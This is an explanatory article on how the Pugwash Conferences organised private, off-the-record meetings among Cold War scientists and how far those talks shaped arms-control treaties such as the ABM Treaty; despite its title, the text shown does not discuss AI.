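# How the Pugwash Conferences worked: private meetings, study groups and their use as a model for AI safety talks

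## What was Pugwash, and what kinds of meeting did it hold?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings where scientists discuss nuclear weapons and other threats to peace. They began in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada, and soldiers, diplomats and policy scholars later joined. For much of the Cold War, they gave Americans and Russians who understood the weapons one of their few chances to talk without negotiating. The organisation, which still exists, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had been its first secretary-general.

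The idea for the conferences came from a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted after the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before his death, and Russell read it to the press in London on 9 July 1955. The eleven signatories warned that a war with such bombs might end the human race and called on scientists to meet and look for ways to avert one. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalls that the organisers first planned to meet in New Delhi in December 1956. The Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising ended that plan, and they turned to Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who had offered to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash.

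Most accounts agree that 22 scientists from ten countries came, but they disagree about how many were Soviet. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Forums and Conferences* lists three in its count by country, which the British Pugwash Group repeats almost word for word. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, by the historians Kraft and Sachse, gives four. The caption to a group photograph in Rotblat's article probably explains the difference. Including the absentees, there are 24 names besides Eaton's, four of them Soviet. Without Vladimir Pavlichenko of Moscow and the British-based physicist Eric Burhop, the remaining 22 match the Canadian group's figures for every country. Rotblat mentions 22 scientists "and their assistants", so the Soviet group was most likely three scientists and an aide.

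The organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. The agenda covered the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, international control, and the responsibility of scientists, and the participants broadly agreed on the main points. Rotblat attributed this largely to the fact that about 70% of them were physicists, who knew one another or at least one another's papers. They decided to carry on, and entrusted the work to a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Rotblat and Cecil Powell from Britain, Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States and Dmitri Skobeltzyn from the Soviet Union. The committee first met in London in December 1957, and from then on it ran Pugwash and chose whom to invite. In 1967 it became the Executive Committee, by then with twelve members.

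Scholars now call such meetings track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people from rival states who have no mandate to negotiate. Track I is official diplomacy. Nobody at a track II meeting can bind a government. This limits what the talks can achieve, but it also makes them attractive, because participants can try out ideas that an official delegate could hardly mention without seeming to offer them. Kraft and Sachse link the rise of such talks to a growing feeling in the late 1950s, among some people close to governments in both blocs, that formal channels were poorly suited to arms control. Lev Artsimovich, a Soviet physicist who later sat on the Continuing Committee, remembered the official diplomacy of those years as an "outdated chariot".

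### Types A, B and C

The participants of 1957 had agreed to continue without agreeing on what. Rotblat and Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, therefore sketched three kinds of meeting:

- Type A would be large. It would deal with general problems and pass resolutions addressed to the world.
- Type B would be smaller. Scientists would use it to clarify their own thinking and to study what scientific progress was doing to society.
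- Type C would be smaller still. It would take up immediate political problems, and its purpose would be to influence national governments.

The two men then sent a questionnaire to scientists in the United States and Britain. Rotblat gives no figures and concedes that the sample was small, but he reports that the great majority supported types B and C about equally and only a few people wanted type A. He mentions no attempt to ask Soviet scientists, which is a notable gap because the poll was about how to hold talks with them.

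The committee debated the question at its December meeting, which Russell chaired. Leo Szilard, a veteran of the American wartime bomb project, attended although he was not a member, and argued strongly for type C. Rabinowitch wanted type B. The choice concerned the purpose of the meetings as well as their size. Influencing a government's pending decision requires a narrow subject and a few people the government listens to. Scientists who are still working out what they think need a wider group and more time, and it matters little whether ministers are paying attention.

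After two days of heated debate, the committee chose both B and C and kept type A for rare public events. Over the next few years Pugwash held about two conferences a year, alternating between B and C. Eventually B became the annual conference, and C became the workshops, each on a single topic, with up to ten a year. At a type A event in Vienna in September 1958, nearly 10,000 people came to hear Russell and other scientists speak. This history rests mainly on an account Rotblat gave more than forty years later, but he and one other person wrote the scheme, and he presents the side he did not take as fairly as any other.

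The annual conference grew large, with 175 participants from 36 countries in London in 1962 and 223 from 47 countries in Munich in 1977. The Canadian Pugwash Group gives the usual range as 150 to 250 for conferences and 30 to 50 for workshops and symposia. A conference had too many people for a single conversation, so from 1961, at a conference in Stowe, Vermont, the organisers divided part of the programme among working groups. Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, puts their size at fifteen to twenty scientists, from both blocs and from non-aligned and developing countries. Each group took one topic and wrote a summary report, which the whole conference then discussed.

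The reports were useful, but participants who must agree on a text by the end of a three- or four-day meeting will spend a good part of it on the wording. By 1981 Martin Kaplan, who then headed the secretariat, was complaining in the Pugwash newsletter (1981) of the "frequently futile battle of words" over drafting reports. At the workshops, the organisers had largely stopped asking for an agreed text.

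Pugwash added study groups and symposia during the 1960s. Study groups each worked on one subject over time, apart from the annual conferences. Symposia, introduced in 1968, were separate meetings on broader themes, and their papers were often published as books.

A small group that kept meeting could do work that a yearly conference could not, partly because its core members came back. An invitation to one Pugwash conference did not guarantee another, and a working group ceased to exist when the conference closed. Each conference also covered many subjects at once, an approach that Etienne Bauer, a French participant, called "too encyclopaedic and repetitive" in a paper for a 1981 symposium on the future of Pugwash. A group with a stable core could return to the point where it had got stuck, commission a paper on it, and meet when events called for it. Patricia Lindop, a British radiobiologist,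 told the same symposium that the specialised groups on biological and chemical weapons had succeeded because a few specialists had worked on one topic for a longer time. Her only evidence was her own experience, which went back to the late 1950s. The workshops on nuclear forces offer a partial test of her claim.

### The Geneva workshops on nuclear forces

On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe. These new American missiles could all strike the Soviet Union, which was already deploying about one SS-20 missile a week, aimed at Western Europe. Four days after NATO's decision, the Pugwash Executive Committee resolved to call a workshop. It met on 19 and 20 January 1980, sooner than any annual conference could have assembled. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and the participants spent most of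 the two days discussing the invasion instead of the missiles.

Francesco Calogero, a physicist at the University of Rome, described the early workshops in a background paper that Pugwash printed. At the second workshop, in April 1980, Calogero and Rotblat proposed two criteria for an agreement on missiles. NATO would deploy no missiles in Europe that could hit the Soviet heartland, and the Soviet Union would deploy no force with large numbers of accurate nuclear warheads. By the third workshop, in December, Calogero had turned these criteria into draft terms. The West would stop developing cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The Soviet Union would also forgo such missiles, and would deploy SS-20s only if the total number of warheads on its intermediate-range missiles did not rise. Calogero estimated that the Soviet Union would therefore have to scrap its older SS-4s and SS-5s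 and stop at 150 to 200 SS-20s.

One man had proposed these terms for discussion. The workshop as a whole urged only that negotiations resume and that neither side change its forces in Europe in the meantime. Ronald Reagan had just won the American presidency, and nobody could say what his administration would accept.

The fourth workshop took place in Geneva on 23 and 24 May 1981, with 24 participants from thirteen countries. The Americans included two professors, Paul Doty of Harvard and Bernard Feld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The academician M. A. Markov, the Communist Party Central Committee official V. I. Kobysh and Pavlichenko came from Moscow. Poland's deputy foreign minister also attended, as did a serving Norwegian general, two retired generals from West Germany and France, a former Dutch defence minister and the English historian E. P. Thompson. Lindop was unhappy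 with the invitations. She wrote that more than half of those invited were not scientists even in a loose sense, although the subject badly needed scientific expertise.

According to the Canadian Pugwash Group, some members of the official negotiating teams also took part in the workshop series and discussed obstacles in the official talks there. The published participant lists for May 1981 and June 1987 only partly support this. Neither identifies anyone as an American or Soviet negotiator, though the 1987 list includes a colonel-general from the Soviet General Staff and a member of China's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing multilateral forum in Geneva. Negotiators may well have attended other workshops, or attended these two under another title. People now often use the name track 1.5 for unofficial talks in which some serving officials take part in a private capacity,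 and that name fits these workshops better than track II.

In his account of the May 1981 discussion, Feld reports opinions without saying who held them. The participants heard a description of the Reagan administration's position, so far as it had one yet. Someone suggested that the administration might eventually propose large cuts in strategic weapons, and that Pugwash should help prepare for this so that no one rejected the offer in haste. They also discussed a recent proposal by the American diplomat George Kennan for an immediate 50% cut on both sides. They disagreed about the European missiles. Some were convinced that public protest would make the NATO deployment impossible. Others worried that such protest put pressure only on Western governments, or that it would provoke a backlash and a harder line.

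Calogero's paper for that meeting shows what a long-running conversation can add. He recalled that before December 1979, Soviet colleagues had dismissed a moratorium on new missiles in Europe as unbalanced, because it would have halted the SS-20s while NATO had nothing under way to halt. In February 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed a moratorium himself. This time NATO and the United States turned it down, and Calogero blamed the same fixation on an exact balance of forces. Someone new to the subject in 1981 would have seen a Soviet offer and a Western refusal, and might have misjudged which side was the obstacle. Calogero thought advocates of restraint had little chance of deciding policy in either camp.

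The workshop's confidentiality covered only who had said what. The newsletter published the agenda, the full list of participants, Calogero's paper, Feld's account and a statement by the Executive Committee. The statement called for negotiations and for both powers to halt their deployments in the meantime.

The series averaged about two workshops a year up to the fifteenth, in June 1987, and the Canadian group counted 24 by the late 1990s, most of them in Geneva. By 1987 the subject had widened from missiles in Europe to nuclear arms control in general. According to Pugwash (1987), 35 people from thirteen countries attended the June workshop, including the former US defense secretary Robert McNamara, the physicist Richard Garwin and Lord Zuckerman, once chief scientific adviser to the British government. They spent the first day on the ABM Treaty, the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting defences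 against ballistic missiles, and the threat that Reagan's missile defence plans posed to it, and the other two days on deep cuts in offensive weapons. Afterwards the Executive Committee called for reductions of at least 10% a year, enough to halve the arsenals in seven years, but said that the statement was its own and not a consensus of the participants.

### European security, and chemical and biological weapons

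The committee that convened the nuclear forces workshops continued to oversee them. The study group on European Security, founded in 1965, drifted away from such oversight, and its history shows what can go wrong when a small group starts to act independently.

It grew out of discontent among scientists from smaller European countries, who felt sidelined at early conferences dominated by Americans, Soviets and Britons. Their main concern was the division of Germany, which was also the hardest subject to discuss because Western travel restrictions often kept East Germans from attending conferences in NATO countries. In 1963 the West German physicist Gerd Burkhardt and his East German colleague Max Steenbeck found a way to start by writing a paper together for that year's conference in Dubrovnik. They shared some passages, and in others each man gave his own view of the same question. Rotblat,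 who coordinated the work, asked them to mark the differences clearly so that nobody would read one half without the other.

The study group continued this conversation outside the conferences. Kraft counts eight meetings between December 1965 and May 1968, with scholars from twelve European countries. The one in Kiel in February 1968 was the first formal Pugwash meeting that either German state had hosted. By then the Continuing Committee disliked the direction of the group's work and the independence it was claiming, and worried that East Europeans were coming to dominate it. Some members were also troubled that economists, lawyers and political scientists had replaced the natural scientists whose expertise had built Pugwash's reputation. The committee closed the group in 1968 and introduced the symposia the same year, partly as a more manageable way to deal with such political subjects.

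The group on chemical warfare lasted much longer. The Canadian Pugwash Group counts 22 workshops on chemical and biological weapons between 1974 and the late 1990s. The eighth, in Geneva in April 1981, shows how close such a group could get to official negotiations. By then the group included people of 25 nationalities, and several were technical advisers to their countries' delegations at the Committee on Disarmament, which was negotiating a ban. The Committee arranged its spring agenda so that it would be discussing chemical weapons while the group was in Geneva.

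Julian Perry Robinson of the University of Sussex and Karlheinz Lohs, an East German toxicologist, wrote up their impressions of the workshop for Pugwash. The participants agreed that a treaty would need some international inspection on site. They considered how inspectors could settle a case in which a country declares a small stock of old weapons and its rivals wrongly believe that it is hiding a large modern one. They also discussed when a state could demand or refuse an inspection, and whether a panel of independent experts might filter out frivolous accusations before they became diplomatic incidents. Robinson and Lohs admitted that the workshop could tell the official delegates little they did not already know about how much access foreign observers should have while a country destroyed its stocks, a central issue in the negotiations. Few purely technical problems remained, and those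 were not holding up the treaty. Some members thought that the group should keep out of politics altogether, but others saw it as a place to try out diplomatic initiatives in private, and suggested some.

The group achieved more later. The Canadian Pugwash group reports that in early 1987 the series led to the first visit by Western chemical weapons specialists to a chemical production complex in Eastern Europe. Pugwash contacts also helped an American expert become the first to see medical records from the disputed 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. These are Pugwash's own claims, but they concern specific events, and a negotiating delegation would have struggled to arrange such access.

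The main authority for the wider achievement is Perry Robinson's own 1998 study of the impact of Pugwash on debates over chemical and biological weapons. Kraft and Sachse cite that study and a paper by Kaplan for the view that Pugwash was influential in the moves to prohibit both kinds of weapon. Perry Robinson was a veteran of the workshops and Kaplan had run the organisation, so both knew the work from the inside and had good reason to think well of it.

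## What did it mean to attend as an individual and speak off the record?

The Continuing Committee decided whom to invite to Pugwash conferences, and nobody could apply. It often relied on personal recommendations from people who had already attended. According to Kraft and Sachse, committee members asked one another about possible guests in letters and phone calls, and in quiet conversations at scientific meetings or on trains. By 1967, about 430 scientists had attended at least once. They became known as Pugwashites, which was the closest thing Pugwash had to membership.

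A personal recommendation gave the committee some assurance that a newcomer could keep a confidence. Critics were also quick to call Pugwash a communist front, so the committee's American and British members tried to invite Western scientists from both left and right, including some with friends in government. Rabinowitch wanted to go further. In a letter of May 1959, quoted in Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* (2020), he asked Rotblat for more people like Edward Bullard, who had led the British delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, and Frederick Seitz, NATO's scientific adviser. He thought the private meetings could do without the "Powells, Paulings, or even Harrison Browns". Powell was a founding member of the committee and Linus Pauling had signed the 1955 manifesto, but in Rabinowitch's view such men cared too little whether governments trusted them.

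The organisers planned to circulate participants' papers beforehand so that sessions could begin with discussion, but in the early years many papers arrived at the last minute. At the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, Patricia Lindop and Cyrus Eaton's assistant Betty Royon got through nearly 1,000 pages, working at night so that everyone had a record of the day's proceedings by morning. The quality of the papers remained a problem for much longer. In the Pugwash newsletter of January 1979, Martin Kaplan asked for brevity and originality in place of the "long-winded platitudes" he associated with the United Nations. The Executive Committee had just decided to skip any agenda item for which it lacked either experts or an adequate paper.

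A conference lasted three to five days, usually in a good hotel. The plenary sessions were like those at an academic meeting, with time for questions, and the working groups met separately. Journalists stayed outside. Rotblat thought that because the meetings were private and participants spoke only for themselves, they could exchange ideas in a way that delegates to official negotiations rarely could.

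Much of the useful talk took place outside the sessions. The organisers set aside small rooms for impromptu meetings and filled the free hours with banquets, picnics, concerts and walks on the beach. This mattered most to the Soviet scientists. Their translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, the aide in the group photograph of 1957, worked for the KGB, so they had to watch what they said in front of him. On a walk with one trusted Western colleague, they could talk without him. Kaplan wrote after a workshop in December 1978 that the private discussions were often as important as anything in the written report.

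### Private but not secret

At the Baden conference near Vienna in the summer of 1959, journalists pestered the participants for interviews, and the leadership settled on the formula "private but not secret" to describe the meetings. Sachse explains that this meant the participants met behind closed doors, and the organisers then sent the proceedings to all Pugwashites and to heads of state, but not to the press.

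Western scientists were much keener on this privacy than Soviet ones. After the Vienna meeting of 1958, Royon's office organised a questionnaire for 35,000 scientists, 5,000 of them in the Soviet Union. Only 20% of the Western scientists replied, and most of those wanted small conferences or study groups on specific problems. In the Soviet Union 83% replied, and the great majority wanted large open meetings that would influence public opinion. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet part of the survey and probably evaluated the answers, so the result may reflect official policy more than the scientists' own views.

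American participants were afraid of criticism in their press at home, which Soviet participants did not face. In September 1960 Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who soon became John F. Kennedy's science adviser, told the Continuing Committee that his colleagues feared attacks at home if they went to the coming conference in Moscow. He wanted as little publicity as possible without giving the impression of absolute secrecy. Some people already associated Pugwash with espionage, and a secret meeting in Moscow was unlikely to reassure them.

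Participants in the December 1978 workshop on managing international crises, like those at the Geneva workshop of May 1981, were mainly keeping private who had said what. The newsletter named all 27 participants, including two officials from the Swiss foreign ministry, and printed a long report that attributed no opinion to anyone present. The report used the wording "the view was expressed" for participants' personal opinions. According to a notice in the same issue, such reports represented the individuals at the meeting, and only the Council or its Executive Committee made official statements for Pugwash.

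Written papers, unlike discussions, could be attributed. The Pugwash newsletter of July 1965 printed abstracts from that year's Venice conference under their authors' names. In one, Gerd Burkhardt, who had taught in Ghana, expressed alarm that local universities produced two science teachers a year when 2,000 were needed. The same issue included a working group's report on science education, written as "we" so that no member had to answer for any one sentence. Participants could therefore put their views on record in a paper and save tentative ideas for the discussion. British Pugwash's *Learning to think in new ways* counts more than 400 conferences, symposia and workshops with published proceedings or reports.

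Kraft and Sachse describe these arrangements as Chatham House rules. The Chatham House Rule, which dates from 1927 and is named after the London headquarters of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. Its full wording also forbids them to reveal who else attended. Pugwash printed the list of participants, but it could be stricter about what they said in public. For the Moscow conference of 1960, the Continuing Committee ruled that nobody could issue any publicity without consulting it, whereas the Chatham House Rule leaves people free to repeat the substance of a discussion.

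Attending as an individual and speaking off the record gave participants little protection from their own governments. Communist states briefed their scientists before a conference and debriefed them afterwards. A Soviet physicist could reasonably hope that his doubts about Soviet policy would stay out of American newspapers, but Moscow might still hear of them, especially if he had voiced them in front of Pavlichenko.

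Discretion also limited Pugwash's public influence. Bertrand Russell's answer, according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), was for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, of which he was also president, to take public positions while Pugwash worked in private. In June 1960 Rotblat acknowledged complaints that hardly anyone outside a small circle knew what Pugwash did, and at the end of 1978 the Executive Committee was still divided over how far to "go public". Sachse thinks a more serious drawback was that a discreet conversation among older scientists was unlikely to change the minds of a younger generation busy designing more sophisticated weapons.

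### Whom did the participants represent?

Rotblat said in 1962 that scientists came to the conferences "representing nobody but ourselves". The British Pugwash Group says that taking part in a private capacity is a basic rule. Both statements are hard to accept as descriptions of who attended and how they got there.

The committee planned its invitations by country. For the conference in Addis Ababa at the end of 1965, planned for about 70 participants, the newsletter listed six places each for the United States and the Soviet Union, four each for China and Britain, and smaller numbers for some forty other countries. A wide spread suited the subject, science in developing countries, and a national quota does not oblige anyone to defend a national position. But the organisers worried about balance between the superpowers in a way that makes little sense for a gathering of private persons.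 In 1960 they postponed the Moscow conference twice, from April to September and then to November, largely because they could not find enough suitable Americans to match the Soviet group.

The Soviet participants had the weakest claim to be attending as private individuals. Communist governments chose people they considered politically reliable. Alexander Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet group, and Dmitri Skobeltzyn both sat on the Continuing Committee and had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat remembered the Soviet participants more warmly, writing that the Academy of Sciences sent its best people, among them the physicists Lev Artsimovich, Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm, and that they were not afraid to disagree with official policy. Both accounts may well be true. A famous academician could probably speak more candidly than an unknown one, but he still needed permission to travel.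 Rotblat was also defending colleagues whose good faith his life's work had depended on.

Western governments were wary of the conferences at first. British officials initially regarded them as "communist front gatherings" and were still undecided in 1959. They then had John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority pick a group of good scientists the government could trust to go to Moscow. The Foreign Office later supported the two conferences held in England in 1962 and, according to Sachse, tried to influence who went and what they said. The US government also became more receptive. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow attended in Moscow shortly before joining the Kennedy administration, and other presidential advisers came to later conferences.

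People still brought their loyalties to the meetings. Kraft and Sachse found that participants constantly postured along national and bloc lines, especially during crises. At Baden in 1959, the sessions on the stalled test-ban talks became very heated, and both sides made accusations. Kraft and Sachse call the idea that scientists could suspend their allegiances a myth, but a useful one, because it gave people a reason to come and helped keep them there when relations were bad.

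Participants' ties to their governments were also useful, because people without connections would have had nobody to report to. The Western leaders of Pugwash knew how close their Soviet colleagues were to power, and valued them partly for that reason. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has called this pattern the "paradox of state strength". In a centralised state, a scientist whom the authorities trusted could reach the leadership more easily than his Western counterpart could, although the Westerner was freer to criticise his government. Rabinowitch told Rotblat in 1959 that Pugwash needed the trust of the "establishments" if it wanted to provide indirect communication between governments.

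Participants who attended Pugwash meetings in a personal capacity could speak freely because, as is usual in track II (unofficial) talks, nobody had to treat a remark as an offer. This did not make them independent of their governments. Governments benefited as much as the scientists did, since they could learn what the other side's advisers were thinking and later say that their own had been speaking for themselves.

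Unlike Pugwash participants, who attend as individuals, participants in the Amaldi Conferences, a separate series of international meetings on arms control, are delegates of national academies of sciences and scientific societies, as Gottstein and Matz (2007) explain in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*. The main purpose is to keep scientists up to date on weapons of mass destruction, so that parliaments and journalists can consult independent experts as well as government ones. Representing an academy helps with this, because the experts will speak in public anyway, but it would hinder someone trying out a possible concession, since the academy might have to answer for it. The contrast with Pugwash is weaker in the Soviet case, because the Academy of Sciences also had a large say in who went to Pugwash.

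### The Moscow congress and Cyrus Eaton

In 1960 the Soviet government was planning a world congress on disarmament in Moscow and invited Pugwash to send delegates. Topchiev presented the request to the Continuing Committee. The argument for accepting was that Pugwash and the congress both wanted nuclear disarmament, and a few members were inclined to agree. Rotblat strongly opposed it because he considered the congress a propaganda exercise that would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee eventually declined. Rotblat later recalled that Topchiev took him aside afterwards and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal.

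The anecdote flatters Rotblat, and he published it four decades after a conversation that nobody else heard. If it is accurate, it shows what attending in a personal capacity did and did not allow. Topchiev had to put his government's request to the committee, but in private he could be glad that it had failed. Rotblat adds that Western governments later tried to use Pugwash for their own purposes too, but he believed it had stayed independent of both sides.

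Eaton's money did more damage. In a 1955 letter to Russell, Eaton, an industrialist, had offered to finance a meeting "anonymously". He ended up paying for the first two conferences in full and for another at Pugwash in August 1959. About a dozen donors raised $24,000 for American participants to travel to the 1958 conference in Austria, and $10,000 of it came from Eaton. Royon's office also did much of the administration. The committee tried to manage without Eaton's money and staff at Baden, and Rotblat thought that conference was poorly organised.

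Eaton was also a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and a loud critic of American foreign policy, and he hosted his own retreats under the Pugwash name. He talked to the press constantly. In June 1958 he issued a public statement discussing the second conference, although the committee had decided not to publish any documents from it. In July 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize at Pugwash before a crowd of about 5,000, and Skobeltzyn came from Moscow to speak. Because reporters were calling the American scientists Eaton's, the scientists could hardly persuade anyone that they represented only themselves.

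The Continuing Committee was afraid to break with Eaton openly, because he might do even more harm if angered. In June 1960 it resolved to limit his role at the Moscow conference and to replace his assistant, Royon, as conference secretary. Although the committee was anxious about its reputation in America, it planned to give her job to Pavlichenko, a KGB man.

That September, Eaton told a news agency that "his" next conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The three American committee members, Rabinowitch, Bentley Glass and Harrison Brown, lost patience. In a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited, they wrote that Eaton had neither initiated the conferences nor had any say in their content. He could attend future conferences as a guest but could not pay for them.

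Sachse's account contains no sign that Eaton steered the discussions, so the letter was probably fair on that point. The harm was to Pugwash's reputation in the United States, where potential donors were already wary of the association. Topchiev thought his colleagues were overreacting and pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and Sachse agrees with him on the second point. The committee had been asking Eaton for discretion for three years, but it found him hard to discipline because it depended on his money.

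### The rules today

Rotblat wrote in 2001 that Pugwash had no written constitution, only certain principles that participants had followed from the beginning. In the Charter that its Council adopted on 10 April 2026, Pugwash commits to bringing people together "in their personal capacities". There is still no formal membership, and participation is open to everyone who shares the organisation's values, but the Charter does not set out how the organisers choose people for a particular meeting. It does require diverse and transparent funding, on terms that protect the organisation's independence, and it rules out interference by business and by political or religious bodies.

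The bylaws that the Pugwash Council adopted in September 2025 apply the same principle to Council members, who may not represent a country, a government, or even a national Pugwash group. The bylaws also make it difficult for the Council to speak in everyone's name. It must first agree to issue a statement and then agree on the text, each time by consensus or by a two-thirds majority of all its members.

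Neither the Charter nor the bylaws contain any rule on confidentiality, attribution or the presence of journalists. British Pugwash still describes the meetings as primarily "off the record", so the custom continues, but participants must trust the organisers and each other to respect it.

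## Did the private talks change what governments did?

Supporters of Pugwash credit it with contributing to three treaties: the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water; the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty; and the 1972 ABM Treaty. Some historians agree. Kai-Henrik Barth, whose 2006 article Kraft and Sachse quote, thought Pugwash meetings generated new ideas that shaped foreign policy, and cited the first two treaties as his main examples.

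Private talks could affect a treaty in several ways. A scientist might hear an argument at a meeting and relay it to his government. Scientists who had come to trust each other might keep talking for years, and some might later hold office. A government might also use a participant to carry a message to its rival. The evidence for these effects varies widely, so a general claim that Pugwash "had influence" is not very useful.

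The claim about the test ban is hard to check. Pugwash scientists had argued about a ban since the 1950s, but governments were negotiating over it at the same time, and there were other unofficial go-betweens. The American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until August 1963, the month the two governments signed the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five more years of official negotiation. Kraft and Sachse report Barth's judgement, but they don't name an idea that went from a Pugwash meeting into either treaty.

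### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

The ABM Treaty is a better test, because historians can follow one argument from the United States to the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s both countries were working on missiles that could shoot down other missiles. A number of American scientists and strategists thought that defending cities this way was dangerous, for two reasons. The cheapest way to beat a defence is to build more warheads, so defences would speed up the arms race. And if both sides had defences, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

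Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces this argument to a loose community of experts inside the United States rather than to Pugwash. The community had several factions, which agreed on enough to stand together against their intellectual and policy rivals. Adler quotes Jerome Wiesner, who was staff director of a government study of nuclear defence in the 1950s. The study convinced him that no defence effort, however large, could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war if the Soviet Union kept pace.

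According to von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defences would fail against a determined opponent and stimulate an arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit such defences. *McNamara and Pugwash* (2009) reports a 1998 interview with Herbert York, a physicist who had been the Pentagon's head of research. York said that Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann spoke for the American side, and Mikhail Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich for the Soviet one. He considered this the one concrete case in which Pugwash had led directly to policy.

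In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical, but later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was noticeably more sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings. Other accounts of his views differ, and there is little record of what the rest of the delegation thought.

Much of this persuasion took place outside the main conferences. A smaller study group on disarmament, with only Americans and Soviets as members, had grown out of Pugwash and met alternately in the two countries. Its members were closer to their governments than most Pugwash participants were, and Soviet officials attended its meeting in December 1967. The group probably would not have existed without Pugwash, because the scientists would hardly have known one another.

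In a 1981 paper, Rotblat recalled that the study group ended abruptly once the Vietnam War became serious, because governments would not let anything that looked official continue. The story supported his argument that Pugwash should stay informal. But the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for well over two years by December 1967, so the break must have come later, or been shorter, than he implied.

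The last step, from the scientists to the Soviet leadership, is the hardest to document. Matthew Evangelista has done the most to reconstruct it, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Only a few men decided Soviet policy on missile defence, among them Brezhnev, the prime minister and the members of a commission on arms control. Several Pugwash scientists knew some of these men or worked under people who did. The leadership also followed the meetings. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist supported limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official opposed them, and news of the disagreement reached the leaders. Evangelista adds that a KGB officer among the participants could have reported to them directly.

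By the time the two governments were negotiating, Soviet officials were defending limits in much the same terms as the American scientists had used. Evangelista concludes that the scientists significantly influenced Soviet policy, and von Hippel writes that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov "helped bring their government around". Both claims are plausible, but the surviving evidence cannot prove them. There is hardly any record of a scientist making the case to a Soviet leader, and much of the evidence shows only that the scientists had the opportunity. The officials' language is not proof either, because a government that wanted a deal might borrow the other side's terms without believing them.

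### Would the treaty have happened anyway?

Soviet scientists could have learned the argument against missile defence from American journals, without Pugwash. Some Soviet opponents of missile defence who never attended a conference seem to have reached their view partly in that way, though Evangelista thinks they were unusually independent-minded. An article written for Americans would explain why missile defence was bad for the United States, which gave a Soviet reader little reason to give it up. At a meeting, an American could explain why limits were also in the Soviet interest, answer objections, and try again a few months later. Pugwash therefore very probably persuaded some Soviets whom reading alone would not have persuaded, at least for some years.

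It is less clear that the Soviet leaders needed persuading. They wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington, their own missile defence projects had gone badly, and American officials were making the same case to them before and during the negotiations. If Soviet technical advisers had already given up on the technology, the country would lose almost nothing by signing a treaty, and the leaders could have signed it without caring about the theory. If some advisers still had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes, the scientists' argument may have been decisive. The known evidence is probably not enough to show which account is right.

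Either way, the scientists were recommending something their leaders already had other reasons to do.

The treaty's effect was also modest. It allowed each country two missile defence sites, cut to one in 1974, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Neither country was about to build a system that could stop a full-scale attack, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing fast after 1972. The treaty probably mattered more because it came out of the first round of strategic arms talks between the superpowers and made later rounds easier. Even if Pugwash deserved all the credit for the treaty, that would not mean it had stopped the arms race.

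Adler and Evangelista disagree less than they seem to. Adler stresses that the American government adopted the experts' theory as its basis for negotiation, so the theory also reached Moscow through official diplomacy. He has described Pugwash as a "switchboard" where people made and maintained connections. Evangelista focuses more on how Soviet scientists used the argument once they had it. The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig calls the scientists "icebreakers", and Kubbig (1998) finds that Pugwash was historically significant as a forum for communication but had clear limits. His view fits the evidence best. Barth's picture of Pugwash as a source of new ideas fits the ABM case worst, because the Americans arrived with the idea and spent their time persuading others of it.

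York thought Pugwash mattered less for its ideas than for bringing together people who had no other good place to meet. He thought it worked especially well because it invited future officials as well as former ones. He mentioned Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's foreign minister, and John Holdren, later a White House science adviser. This is a fair point, but York chose these examples in hindsight. Pugwash invited hundreds of well-connected people over forty years, and some of them were bound to end up in government.

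### PENNSYLVANIA

In 1967 a small Pugwash meeting became a back channel, a private route for messages between governments. Three French scientists, three Americans and two Soviets met in Paris that June with Rotblat, Pugwash's secretary-general, and worked out a formula for halting the escalation of the Vietnam War. One of the Americans was Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and a consultant to the US government.

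The group needed someone who could take a message to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader. Herbert Marcovich, a French Pugwashite, went with Raymond Aubrac, a hero of the French Resistance. Ho was an old friend of Aubrac's and godfather to his daughter. They spent four days in Hanoi in July and saw Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong. Kissinger debriefed them in Paris when they returned.

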